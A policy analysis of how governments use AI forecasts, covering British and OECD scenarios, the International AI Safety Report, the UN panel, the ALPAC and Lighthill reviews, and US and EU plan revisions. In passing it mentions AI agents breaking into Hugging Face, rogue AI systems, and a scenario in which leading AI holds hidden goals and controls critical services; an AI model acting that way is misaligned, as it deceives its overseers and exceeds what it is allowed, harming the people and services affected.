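- In Open Frontier, the authority could switch to a cheap downloadable model, but criminals have such models too and could use them to impersonate taxpayers.
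- In Augmented Growth, the plan works, and staff supervise the calls.
- In Transformation Economy, the AI needs little supervision, but Britain's access to the best models may depend on its relations with the United States, and the staff it replaces struggle to find work that pays as well.
- In Take-Off, the AI is better than any human adviser, but the leading systems have hidden goals and control critical services.

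A contract that lets the authority change supplier would help in at least two of these futures. Keeping enough trained staff to take over the calls would help in several. The officials can agree on both precautions without agreeing on which future is most likely. But both cost money, and to decide how much to spend, the officials would need some idea of the probabilities, which the exercise doesn't provide.

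The office declines to say how likely each scenario is. It argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. Yet some of its own findings make certain scenarios look more likely than others. For example, it expects a few companies to keep dominating frontier AI until 2030, which makes Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete, look the least likely.

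People who use the scenarios also have to make such judgments. The health department adapted them to test its strategies, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and people in the AI industry. It kept only the three futures with advanced AI because it thought the important question for the health service was how Britain would use and govern such systems. This makes sense for a study of whether hospitals are ready for capable AI, but it would be risky for a budget that counts on savings from AI, because those savings might be small in both of the futures the department dropped. Because the scenarios have no stated probabilities, each department supplies its own, and nobody outside can check them.

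### The OECD's four trajectories

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) addressed the narrower question of how capable the best AI systems will be. They reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts and described four futures using the OECD's nine capability scales.

| | UK, June 2026 | OECD, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
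| What varies | Capability, access, security, adoption, job losses, global cooperation | Capability |
| Progress stops near the 2025 level | No such future | Progress Stalls |
| Progress slows | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Progress Slows |
| Progress continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Progress Continues |
| Progress speeds up | Take-Off | Progress Accelerates |
| Probabilities | None | None |

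The scenarios differ mainly at the slow end of the range. Even in the slowest British scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. In Progress Stalls, AI still loses track of long tasks and needs detailed instructions. A ministry that tested its plans only against the British scenarios would not consider what to do if progress stopped.

The OECD paper is more useful to research funders because it includes variations in which one ability falls behind or moves ahead. In "Forgetful AI", systems become much better at reasoning and creative work but cannot retain what they learn on the job. In "Simple Robots", robotics advances faster than expected while progress in other abilities slows. A research agency could ask which of these gaps its grants might close.

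Hobbs and colleagues often faced conflicting evidence. Randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found that programmers using AI assistants completed 26% more tasks. A different trial found that AI slowed experienced developers by about 20%, although they believed it had made them faster. These results support different scenarios for AI progress, because if AI greatly speeds up programming, it may also speed up the development of better AI.

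The paper reports both and concludes that AI's effect on its own development "could be limited or transformative". Either side of the dispute could accept this sentence, but it gives the two possibilities equal standing. A planner would want to know which trials most resemble the work of an AI company and whether newer tools would change the result, and the sentence answers neither question.

A future counts as plausible in the paper if the evidence is too weak to rule it out, a low bar that all four futures meet. The nine experts' expectations are more informative. They expected performance in 2030 to be at levels that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, although all of them thought a wide range was plausible. These expectations appear in a late chapter but not in the executive summary, where a busy minister would look for them.

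### Checking the futures against events

In AI Disappoints, one of the original British scenarios, capabilities improved more slowly than expected and investors looked elsewhere. By June 2026, the Government Office for Science was reporting that capabilities had advanced dramatically and that investment by the largest technology companies had more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. It replaced the scenario with Slow Burn and wrote that AI was unlikely to "conclusively disappoint".

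It is too early to judge the updated set, but events in 2026 already resemble parts of several scenarios. The US government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, as happens in the more advanced British scenarios. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and rogue AI systems cause serious trouble in Open Frontier, a scenario in which progress is slow. The office is probably right that the real future will contain elements of every scenario, but this also means that no event could show the set to be wrong.

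The numbers behind the scenarios are easier to check. The British report notes that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold increase in 23 months implies a doubling about every three months. An annex to the report gives a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, 4 minutes would have grown to only about 40 minutes in those 23 months. The annex fits a trend over a longer period, while the first comparison uses two models. A department could easily use one doubling time without noticing the other.

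The OECD paper gave each scenario its own task length. It started from METR data in which the longest software task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate was 137 minutes, and from a doubling time of seven months.

| Future | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030, as printed | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling | 4 hours | Half a day |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Six days |
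| Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days | Three and a half months |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month | Over four months |

The last column differs from the printed figures because the paper seems to use 24-hour days. It counts a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 30 full days, whereas METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. A reader who takes "24 days" to mean 24 working days will underestimate the projection by a factor of three.

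The lowest of these scenarios, Progress Stalls, was out of date when the paper appeared on 3 February 2026. The paper's evidence ended in October 2025, and METR's January table already listed Claude Opus 4.5 with a time horizon of 320 minutes, longer than the scenario allows for 2030. Progress could still stop at any time, but at a higher level than the paper describes.

The higher scenarios, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates, also started too slowly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Counting from October 2025, both scenarios would reach 12 hours only in early 2027, about a year after the model's release. Even after the 40% cut that METR thinks possible, the model was more than six months ahead of both, though METR's change of task set may explain part of the gap. A scenario's starting point can quickly go out of date while a report is in review.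 The gap doesn't show that progress will accelerate until 2030, since a slowdown can follow a fast start.

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, the governments also agreed to support a shared report on the science of AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each in time for another summit. The reports cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them, but they do not recommend policies.

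Researchers draft the chapters. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate experts to a panel that comments on the drafts, and other specialists also review them. Bengio and the writers then decide what to change. Governments don't vote on the wording, so none of them can delete an inconvenient finding. They can also accept the report easily, because doing so commits them to nothing. Even so, the United States supported the first full report but not the second.

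When experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report states the disagreement and explains the reasons for it, rather than taking a vote or averaging their answers. For example, the February 2026 edition says that progress to 2030 could range from a plateau to rapid acceleration, the same range that the OECD's four scenarios cover.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two reports are closely connected. According to the page for the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the scenario paper contributed to the 2026 Safety Report. The Safety Report's writers also advised the OECD authors, who interviewed Bengio as one of their nine experts. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, later reviewed the British scenarios. Experts on the subject are scarce and it is sensible to consult them more than once, but a minister who reads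 the same range in three documents has not received three independent opinions.

### Why the writers added Key Updates

A yearly report on AI can go out of date before it is published. Writing on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored much higher than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front of the report saying that progress might be faster than the chapters suggested.

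In late 2025 the International AI Safety Report began publishing shorter reports, called Key Updates, between its full editions. The first, in October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and cut the wait for new findings on capabilities from a year to less than nine months. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

It also explained that developers were now getting much of their progress from further training after the initial phase, and from letting models use more computing power while answering. Some laws, including California's, identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, so a model can now become more capable after training without crossing the threshold.

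The updates did not solve the problem of timing. UK AISI replaced its own estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks after three months, so a report published every few months will still sometimes rely on old figures. The updates gave readers more recent evidence of AI's capabilities, but experts disagreed as widely as before about future progress.

### The UN panel and the climate comparison

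The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader base because every member state had a say in the resolution that created it. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General recommends the 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

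These rules give small and poor countries more influence than they have over the Safety Report, which gets much of its support from Britain. They also make it harder for governments to dismiss the panel as a club of rich countries. The disadvantage is that 40 people with very different specialities had only about four months to produce their first report, which they called preliminary.

The report forecasts, without giving a date, that AI agents will complete programming tasks that take days or weeks. This goes beyond the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario and seems to fall between its two middle scenarios. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, which makes it even harder to treat the reports as separate opinions.

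Commentators compare both efforts with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Writers under the chair, plus advisers whom governments nominate | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints | Authors whom the IPCC selects, mostly from governments' nominees |
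| Who settles the wording | The chair and writers | The panel | Governments approve the main summaries line by line |
| Main reports | Yearly, with updates in between | Yearly | Every five to seven years |
| Recommends policies | No | No | No |

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments bargain over wording. But once they have approved a summary, they cannot easily dispute it in later negotiations. Neither AI report has that advantage, and the IPCC process would be hard to copy because AI changes too much during a five-to-seven-year cycle.

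The IPCC's treatment of uncertainty would be easier to borrow. The IPCC defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" as at least 90%. It estimates how much warming each path of future emissions would probably cause, but not how likely each path is, since that depends on what people decide. AI reports could similarly estimate, for example, the chance that AI will complete month-long software projects by 2030 if the computing power used for training keeps growing at its present rate.

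Such estimates would be less reliable than the climate ones. Physicists have tested models that link greenhouse gases to temperature, while the link between computing power and useful abilities is a pattern in past data. Still, a planner can learn more from a rough probability with a clear condition than from a list of futures that experts cannot rule out.

### Whether a wide range is any use

Critics object that a range from plateau to rapid acceleration covers almost every possibility and so gives planners little to act on. If a research ministry with a fixed budget is told to prepare for every scenario, it may spread its money thinly or keep its existing plan, which will fit at least one of them.

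Defenders reply that a narrower range would claim knowledge that nobody has. The OECD's own calculations support them. In the Progress Accelerates scenario, each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, in 2034 at 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration. Nobody has measured the rate well enough to choose between 2027 and 2037.

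The record of confident estimates also supports those who defend a wide range of scenarios. Experts in recent surveys underestimated benchmark scores, and METR's measurements overtook the OECD's central path within months. A panel that had narrowed its range in 2025 to the outcomes most experts expected might well have excluded what happened next.

But the defence justifies wide ranges only where the evidence is that weak, and the reports could be more specific in three ways without overstating what is known. They could remove possibilities that are already out of date, such as the level at which AI stops improving in the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario. They could state in the summary which outcomes the experts think more likely, next to the full range. And they could list the measurements that would show which scenario is unfolding. The British guidance tells departments to ask what they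 would need to monitor, but leaves the answer to them. A shared list of measurements, with thresholds and dates, would make it easier for ministries to fund programmes in stages.

Even then, a long commitment such as training programmers for the 2030s would be a bet on one part of the range. A government cannot determine from the scenarios or the scientific reports how large a bet would be reasonable.

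### Looking for decisions that cite the reports

Governments and international bodies have used this work in discussions. OECD (2025) reports that an earlier set of scenarios by its expert group was a key input to a meeting of its Global Strategy Group on the future of AI governance. In Britain, the Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its scenarios to test policies. It describes one case in detail, from the health department, which ended with better scenarios for health and social care, but it mentions no policy that changed as a result.

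Government documents use the Safety Report mainly as a source of facts. The British scenarios cite the 2026 edition for what AI can already do, such as passing professional exams in law and medicine. These citations matter because departments use the scenarios as a common starting point for their plans. However, the citations cover present capabilities, on which the writers largely agree, rather than the disputed range for 2030.

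The Safety Report's closest link to a law is in California. The governor's expert group on frontier AI used the report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and the legislature drew on the group's findings when it wrote the state's law on frontier models. The Safety Report was one source among many, and the lawmakers might have required the same disclosures without it. Both the group and the British scenarios used the report's account of risks, which a legislature can act on without deciding how fast AI will advance.

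## How findings changed research programmes in Britain and the United States

Few governments can point to an AI programme they changed because of a recent expert report. Two older reviews had a much clearer effect. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of American scientists, found no practical case for machine translation, and in 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reported that AI had mostly failed to deliver what its researchers expected. Funding for both kinds of work then became harder to get. Both reviews were mainly capability assessments, but many people also read them as forecasts.

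### What the American committee had to decide

By the early 1960s the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded machine translation research for about a decade, mainly because they wanted to read Russian documents. In October 1963 the NSF's director, on behalf of all three agencies, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee to advise them. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins notes in *ALPAC* (1996) that two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

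ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) accepted two reasons for an agency to fund machine translation research. The work could be good science that was relevant to the agency, or it could promise to cut costs, improve performance or meet an operational need fairly soon. The committee applied the second, practical standard because the agencies had mostly funded the research for practical purposes. Even researchers who hoped to learn how language works would therefore have to compete on the cost of translation.

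They then asked whether the government needed more translation. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal translation office, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Another 500 or so were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators.

The committee also pointed out that agencies had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related research in ten years, more than the government's yearly translation bill of about $13 million. But at $2 million a year, the research would have been a good investment if it had eventually cut that bill by even a third, so the case against it depended on how likely it was to succeed.

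### People against machines

To compare quality, the committee used a test by the American Institutes for Research in which people read three English versions of Russian scientific documents: a human translation, raw computer output, and computer output that an editor had corrected.

| Compared with readers of a human translation | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
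| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

John Carroll, the psychologist on the committee, ran his own experiment with six translations, three by people and three by computers. His raters were 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian and 18 people who read scientific Russian well. They scored single sentences from 1 to 9 for intelligibility. Accuracy was harder to score, so Carroll had the raters study a translated sentence, then read the original (or, for the students, a careful English version of it) and say how much information it added, as a measure of how much the translation had lost. He found that people took about twice as long to read raw computer output as a human translation.

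The committee put a price on that extra time:

$$S = C_H - C_M - WN(T_M - T_H)$$

Here $S$ is an agency's saving per 1,000 Russian words from using unedited machine translation. $C_H$ and $C_M$ are the costs of human and machine translation, $W$ is a reader's hourly pay, $N$ is the number of readers, and $T_M$ and $T_H$ are the hours each reader needs for the machine and human versions. By the committee's figures, human translation cost $21.60 and machine translation $7.63, but the machine version took each reader an extra 80 cents' worth of time. Machine translation therefore saved $13.17 if one person read the document, but cost 43 cents more than human translation if 18 people did.

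One agency routinely made 175 copies of about nine in ten of its translations. The committee counted each copy as a reader, and with 175 readers machine translation would have cost about $126 more per 1,000 words than human translation. But the committee suspected elsewhere that agencies translated a good deal that nobody read, and it recommended a study of the problem. If only one copy in ten was read, the two methods would have cost almost exactly the same.

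The committee had a better case against edited output. The Air Force's operation, the main one of this kind, cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for outside contractors and $21.60 for the Joint Publications Research Service. An average document took the Air Force 109 days, most of them spent on editing, production and waiting. The Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

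Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found some satisfied users. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists had regularly used raw machine translations for two years. These were no cheaper than human translations there, but they arrived much sooner. A physicist who wants to know today whether a Russian paper is worth reading may accept bad grammar, but the committee's formula gave no value to faster delivery.

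### Where the money went after ALPAC

ALPAC recommended that the government fund computational linguistics as a science, without expecting better translations from it soon. It also recommended funding practical work to make human translation faster and cheaper. A German military agency had already shown one way to do this by having a computer print a list of the technical terms in each document. Translators without such a list needed 66% more time on average.

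Pierce, the committee's chairman, proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics at four or five centres. The committee was asking agencies to move money from translation to linguistics, but the report's reviewers feared that officials who read only the report might stop funding both. Pierce wrote the proposal in response to that concern.

Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and convinced the public and other scientists that the field was hopeless. But he thinks people exaggerate its effect. Projects at the Universities of Washington and Michigan had already ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown University had received no money since 1963. Wayne State University continued its work until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson reported that the sponsors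 had been losing faith and cutting funds for four or five years before the report came out.

The committee's own accounts show a more uneven decline. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, jumped to just over $2 million in 1964, then dropped to $680,000 in 1965. Some officials had clearly begun to withdraw funding before the report appeared. The report probably did more to prevent funding from returning than to cut it, since anyone who wanted to restart a programme now had to argue against the National Academy of Sciences' findings.

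### Lighthill's two months

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who had never worked on AI, for an independent view. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished in July 1972. The council published his survey early the next year, with replies from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

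He sorted the field into three categories:

- Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading print, translating or working out chemical structures.
- Category B, building robots, covered machines that imitate a human skill without doing a useful job. It included programs that played chess or stacked blocks on a table. Lighthill also called it a bridge, because he thought its purpose was to supply ideas to the other two.
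- Category C used computers to study the central nervous system and the psychology of people and animals.

Lighthill found some respectable work in automation and in the study of the brain, though less than researchers had hoped. He was much harsher about category B, the work meant to connect those two areas, and its weakness made him doubt that AI was a single field. He wrote that "in no part of the field" had discoveries produced the major impact that researchers once promised.

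Lighthill mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion. If a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster lets the robot look only three steps further ahead. Programs avoided the explosion when they were given a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, which used chemists' knowledge to infer a molecule's structure from measurements of its fragments. He took such successes as evidence against general-purpose methods.

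Lighthill's report on whether Britain should fund AI drew partly on American evidence. It called machine translation the most notorious disappointment of all, citing a 1966 review by the US National Academy of Sciences that had considered the cost of translating Russian scientific papers. The report added that no later work had shaken the review's conclusion.

### Replies, cuts and the Alvey programme

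The council printed comments by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and by Roger Needham, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Donald Michie. Sutherland objected mainly to Lighthill's categories. He argued that much of the work in category B, which Lighthill called a bridge, was basic research with its own aim of discovering what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. This is a serious criticism, because Lighthill had judged category B by its usefulness to engineers and brain scientists. By that standard, a program that helped neither group was a failure, even if researchers learned something from it about reasoning in general. Other researchers pointed out that they had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and were working on ways around it.

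In June 1973 Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the American AI researcher John McCarthy debated the findings with Lighthill on BBC television.

The account accompanying the Lighthill papers online describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics, including those at the funding council, that lasted almost a decade, though it adds that AI research continued. Popular histories make the stronger claim that the government ended support for AI at most British universities. Lighthill's influence is hard to isolate because the council already had specialist reports on the field and was already dealing with the dispute over Edinburgh's computer. Lighthill had also asked the council to treat his survey as one layman's opinion to read alongside the rest.

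Confidence began to return in September 1982, when researchers met to review "intelligent knowledge-based systems", programs that apply stored expert knowledge to a problem. The council, by then the Science and Engineering Research Council, accepted their findings, and the subject became part of the Alvey programme, a national effort in advanced computing that involved government, companies and universities. Japan had recently started its own large computing programme, which gave British officials a commercial as well as a scientific reason to change their minds.

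The Alvey programme only partly reversed Lighthill's verdict. It restored funding to a field he had discouraged, but directed the money to knowledge-based systems, which followed the approach he had praised in DENDRAL.

### Right about the programs, wrong about the field

| | ALPAC | Lighthill |
|---|---|---|
| Finding about the present | No computer could usefully translate general scientific text without a human editor | General methods failed on large problems, and programs needed detailed knowledge of their subject |
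| How it held up | Mostly right, though some scientists found raw output useful | Mostly right for the programs of 1972 |
| Expectation about the future | No "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation | Researchers would abandon category B within 25 years |
| What happened | The technology did take decades, but work continued abroad and machine translation is now commonplace | Researchers went on building robots and general problem-solvers |

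In his 25-year forecast, Lighthill also predicted that automation would become ordinary engineering and that the brain studies would join psychology and neurobiology, according to *Lighthill report*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. These predictions have proved more accurate, but he was too pessimistic about particular skills. He thought handwriting recognition looked "completely out of reach", yet by the late 1990s American banks were using computers to read handwritten cheques.

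The optimists' forecasts were less accurate. The director of Georgetown's project told Nelson in 1967 that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four or five years. Scientists wrote to Lighthill that machines might have an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and surpass people by 2000. A government that had followed these forecasts instead would have wasted a good deal of money.

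ALPAC was also more careful than its reputation suggests. It acknowledged that machine translation could arrive suddenly, though it thought this very unlikely. It quoted Victor Yngve of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the knowledge it required.

The mistakes were mostly in how the findings were used. The reviewers had examined programs that followed rules written by people. Most of today's translation systems learn from huge collections of text, a method that hardly existed then, so tests of the old programs could not have measured it. A government can allow for such changes by paying for a little basic research and testing again after a few years. Pierce's proposal would have funded the research, but neither review set a date for a new assessment.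 According to Hutchins, American officials took two decades to begin correcting their position, while progress continued in Europe and Japan. He faults ALPAC for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies when growing international trade was about to create many more customers for translation.

### Seven strategies, then eight, then nine

The United States first published its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* in 2016, and officials are supposed to revise it as AI changes. Three presidents have each published one version.

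| | October 2016 | June 2019 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Obama | Trump | Biden |
| Strategies | Seven | Eight | Nine |
| What is new | Long-term research; collaboration between people and AI; ethical, legal and social effects; safety and security; shared data; standards and benchmarks; the research workforce | Partnerships between government and others, especially companies | International collaboration |
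| Main rewording | None, as the first plan | The original seven stay | Long-term research becomes "fundamental and responsible" research |
| Reason given | To direct federal money to work that industry is unlikely to fund | Advances since 2016 and the growing importance of partners outside government | The need for a "principled and coordinated" approach to work with other countries |

FedManager's *White House Updates AI Strategy* reported that the partnerships of 2019 were meant to bring together government, industry and research universities. The Center for Data Innovation's *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI* (2019) welcomed them as a way to give researchers more data, facilities and expertise. The addition of partnerships was based partly on evidence, because companies by then had computing power and data that few universities could afford. But that evidence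 was about who owned the resources, and it showed little about what AI systems could do.

The international strategy of 2023 depends even less on findings about AI capability. It fits a president who wanted to work with allies on AI, and a more nationalist administration could drop it without disputing any test results.

AI changed far more than the plan did between the second version and the third. Akin Gump's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2023) notes that the third version was the first update since 2019. In those nearly four years, language models went from a research topic to a product with millions of users, while the plan gained one strategy, on diplomacy, and a few minor wording changes.

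The 2016 headings may have been well chosen, since a field still needs safety research and good data whatever its systems can do. They are also so broad that they are very hard to contradict. "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems" would suit software that sorts photographs as well as software that breaks into computer networks. The text under each heading follows the technology more closely, but an assessment has changed a research programme only if officials move money or staff because of it, and the headings cannot show that. Judging by the strategies alone, changes of administration explain more than findings about capability do.

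### The update due in May 2026

The three years that the law allows between updates ended on 23 May 2026, and there is no public sign of a successor.

NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, published a request for public comments on 29 April 2025 and closed it a month later, according to its *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). The office asked how officials could rewrite "the previous administration's" plan so that America could secure its position as the "unrivaled world leader in AI". The new version was to cover federal research over the next three to five years.

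The wording of the request shows that much of the rewriting had a political motive. It names the previous administration as the source of the old plan and sets world leadership as the aim, and neither depends on evidence about AI's progress. Respondents could still have offered such evidence, for example by showing that companies neglect a kind of safety research that universities could do. But if officials finish the plan now, they will be using comments from May 2025, nine months before Anthropic released the model whose 12-hour time horizon strained METR's tests.

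On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of actions for agencies on AI research, infrastructure and diplomacy. According to the House Science Committee, it followed an order Trump signed that January on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Curl's index of the plan includes an instruction for OSTP, the White House science office, to publish a new research plan. OSTP therefore had both a presidential instruction and a legal duty to do so.

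*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, checked the public record for progress on all 103 recommendations it counted in the Action Plan. As of 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the institute could not verify the other 33 from public information. The report's account of the year's work mentions no new research plan.

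The institute observes that the administration has done best on recommendations that a department can satisfy by issuing a document. A research plan is one of these, since OSTP can write it without a new power line or a foreign partner. The delay therefore probably reflects low priority or disagreement rather than practical difficulty, though officials have not explained it publicly.

### Priorities without the plan

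Each year the budget office and OSTP tell federal agencies which research to favour in their spending requests. The September 2025 memo put AI and quantum computing first for fiscal 2027, as Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported. It justified this by competition, on the grounds that American dominance "is not guaranteed" and that the country's adversaries are competing as whole nations.

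In July 2026 OSTP published *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report on American research in general, together with the budget memo for fiscal 2028. The report calls on agencies to fund individual scientists more than established institutions, rely less on slow peer review by consensus, and build laboratories in which AI helps to run experiments. According to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?*, agencies with at least $3 billion in research funds had 90 days to submit action plans. Linking the strategy to the budget makes it harder for agencies to set aside, because they cannot easily ignore the office that reviews their spending requests. The AI research plan has always had a less direct link to the budget.

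The same budget process can also cut funding that the strategy needs. For fiscal 2027 the president asked Congress to cut the NSF by more than half, the Energy Department's Office of Science by 15% and the National Institutes of Health by 12%. The NSF supports much of the country's academic AI research. Its shared computing programme, the National AI Research Resource, has served more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to the Wilson Center. Congress makes the final decision on spending and may refuse the cuts. But the request was not based on any finding that AI research needed less money, and it could affect that research more than any new strategy would.

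The Genesis Mission is the AI programme that the administration most wants to expand. Trump signed the order for it on 24 November 2025, according to the White House web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. The Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a shared AI platform for research. OSTP says the aim is to double the productivity of American research, and it wants the government to "fully fund and scale" the programme.

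The Genesis order sets stricter review requirements than the research plan. It requires the Energy Department to list at least 20 scientific challenges and review the list every year to reflect progress and national needs. The department must also report to the president each year on how the platform is working and what researchers have achieved with it. The first report was due in November 2026. However, the department is reviewing its own programme and reporting to the president who ordered it.

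It is also unclear how anyone would tell whether research productivity had doubled. Counting scientific papers could mislead officials, because AI could double the number by speeding up the writing without producing any more discoveries. Waiting for new drugs or working fusion reactors may take twenty years. The department could choose a few of its challenges, record how long a typical result takes now, and measure again each year.

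In August 2026 the White House published another strategy, the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which describes how research should support national security. It meets a requirement of the CHIPS and Science Act rather than supplying the missing plan. The White House promises to follow it with more detailed strategies for single technologies, so The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* expects an AI plan later. That plan would not by itself satisfy the 2020 Act, which requires a plan for federal AI research as a whole.

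### What auditors can check

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government for Congress. It starts a review when a law requires one or a congressional committee asks for one. Its auditors read an agency's documents, interview officials and compare what they find with a law, the agency's own policy or the GAO's published criteria. The agency can comment on a draft before the GAO publishes its findings and recommendations. In later years, the GAO checks whether the agency has acted on them, but it cannot force the agency to do so.

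Since 2004 the GAO has judged national strategies partly by whether they contain goals and performance measures and explain what the work will cost and who will do it. In 2022 it applied such criteria to the Pentagon's AI strategy and accompanying plans, and found that they had some but not all of the features of a complete strategy.

More recently, the GAO reviewed how agencies buy AI. According to the Wilson Center, the GAO found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal purchasing, were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. The GSA has made purchasing easier, as the Action Plan called for. But if agencies don't record which products worked, they will have no better evidence for choosing the next ones.

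Auditors have the same problem with a plan that lacks measurable goals. If the research plan tells agencies to "expand partnerships", the GAO can confirm that they signed some, but not that they signed enough or that the research improved, because nobody defined "enough" or "improved" beforehand. A goal such as "halve the time that outside researchers wait for access to federal computers by 2028" (an invented example) would let auditors check the result and let officials see in 2027 whether they were falling behind.

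The Wilson Center met this difficulty in its own audit. Most of its evidence of progress consists of guidance, announcements, calls for proposals and new task forces, with much less evidence that agencies had trained workers or improved purchasing. It lists CAISI's published evaluations of three models, all Chinese, but found no public record of how agencies had used the results. The number of actions in the same Action Plan also depends on how one treats joint tasks. Curl counts about 125 to 150, so a claim that the government has completed a given share of the plan means little without an explanation of the count.

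The Wilson Center wants Congress to require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. Congress could also ask the GAO to look into the overdue research plan. GAO auditors could find out how far the drafting has got and whether anyone working on the plan has used CAISI's test results, but they could not make OSTP publish it.

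## How the EU, the UK, Japan and China revise their plans

The United States requires an update of its AI research plan at least every three years, and officials appear to have missed the latest deadline without penalty. The European Union has set many more deadlines and lets officials act before they fall due. Britain leaves revision to ministers, Japan intends to revise its plan every year, and China sets targets in stages and adjusts its policies in between. For each of the last four, this section describes who judges what AI can do, what triggers a revision, how often one is due, who decides, and what changed last time.

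### The review clauses in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates companies and public bodies, whereas the American plan guides research money. It bans some uses of AI, such as most emotion recognition at work, and sets strict requirements for others that it calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators expected both lists to go out of date. The European Commission's *Article 112*, the official text of the main review clause, requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to carry out these reviews:

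| Subject | First due | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Within the Act's first years | Every year |
| High-risk areas, transparency duties, supervision | 2 August 2028 | Every four years |
| Powers and resources of the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Standards for energy-efficient models | 2 August 2028 | Every four years |
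| Voluntary codes of conduct | 2 August 2028 | Every three years |
| The whole Act | 2 August 2029 | Every four years |
| Enforcement | 2 August 2031 | No |

The Commission can add a high-risk use by itself if the use falls within one of the eight areas the Act already covers, such as employment or policing. It does this through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. A new ban requires ordinary legislation.

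In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Rules for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the review dates in Article 112.

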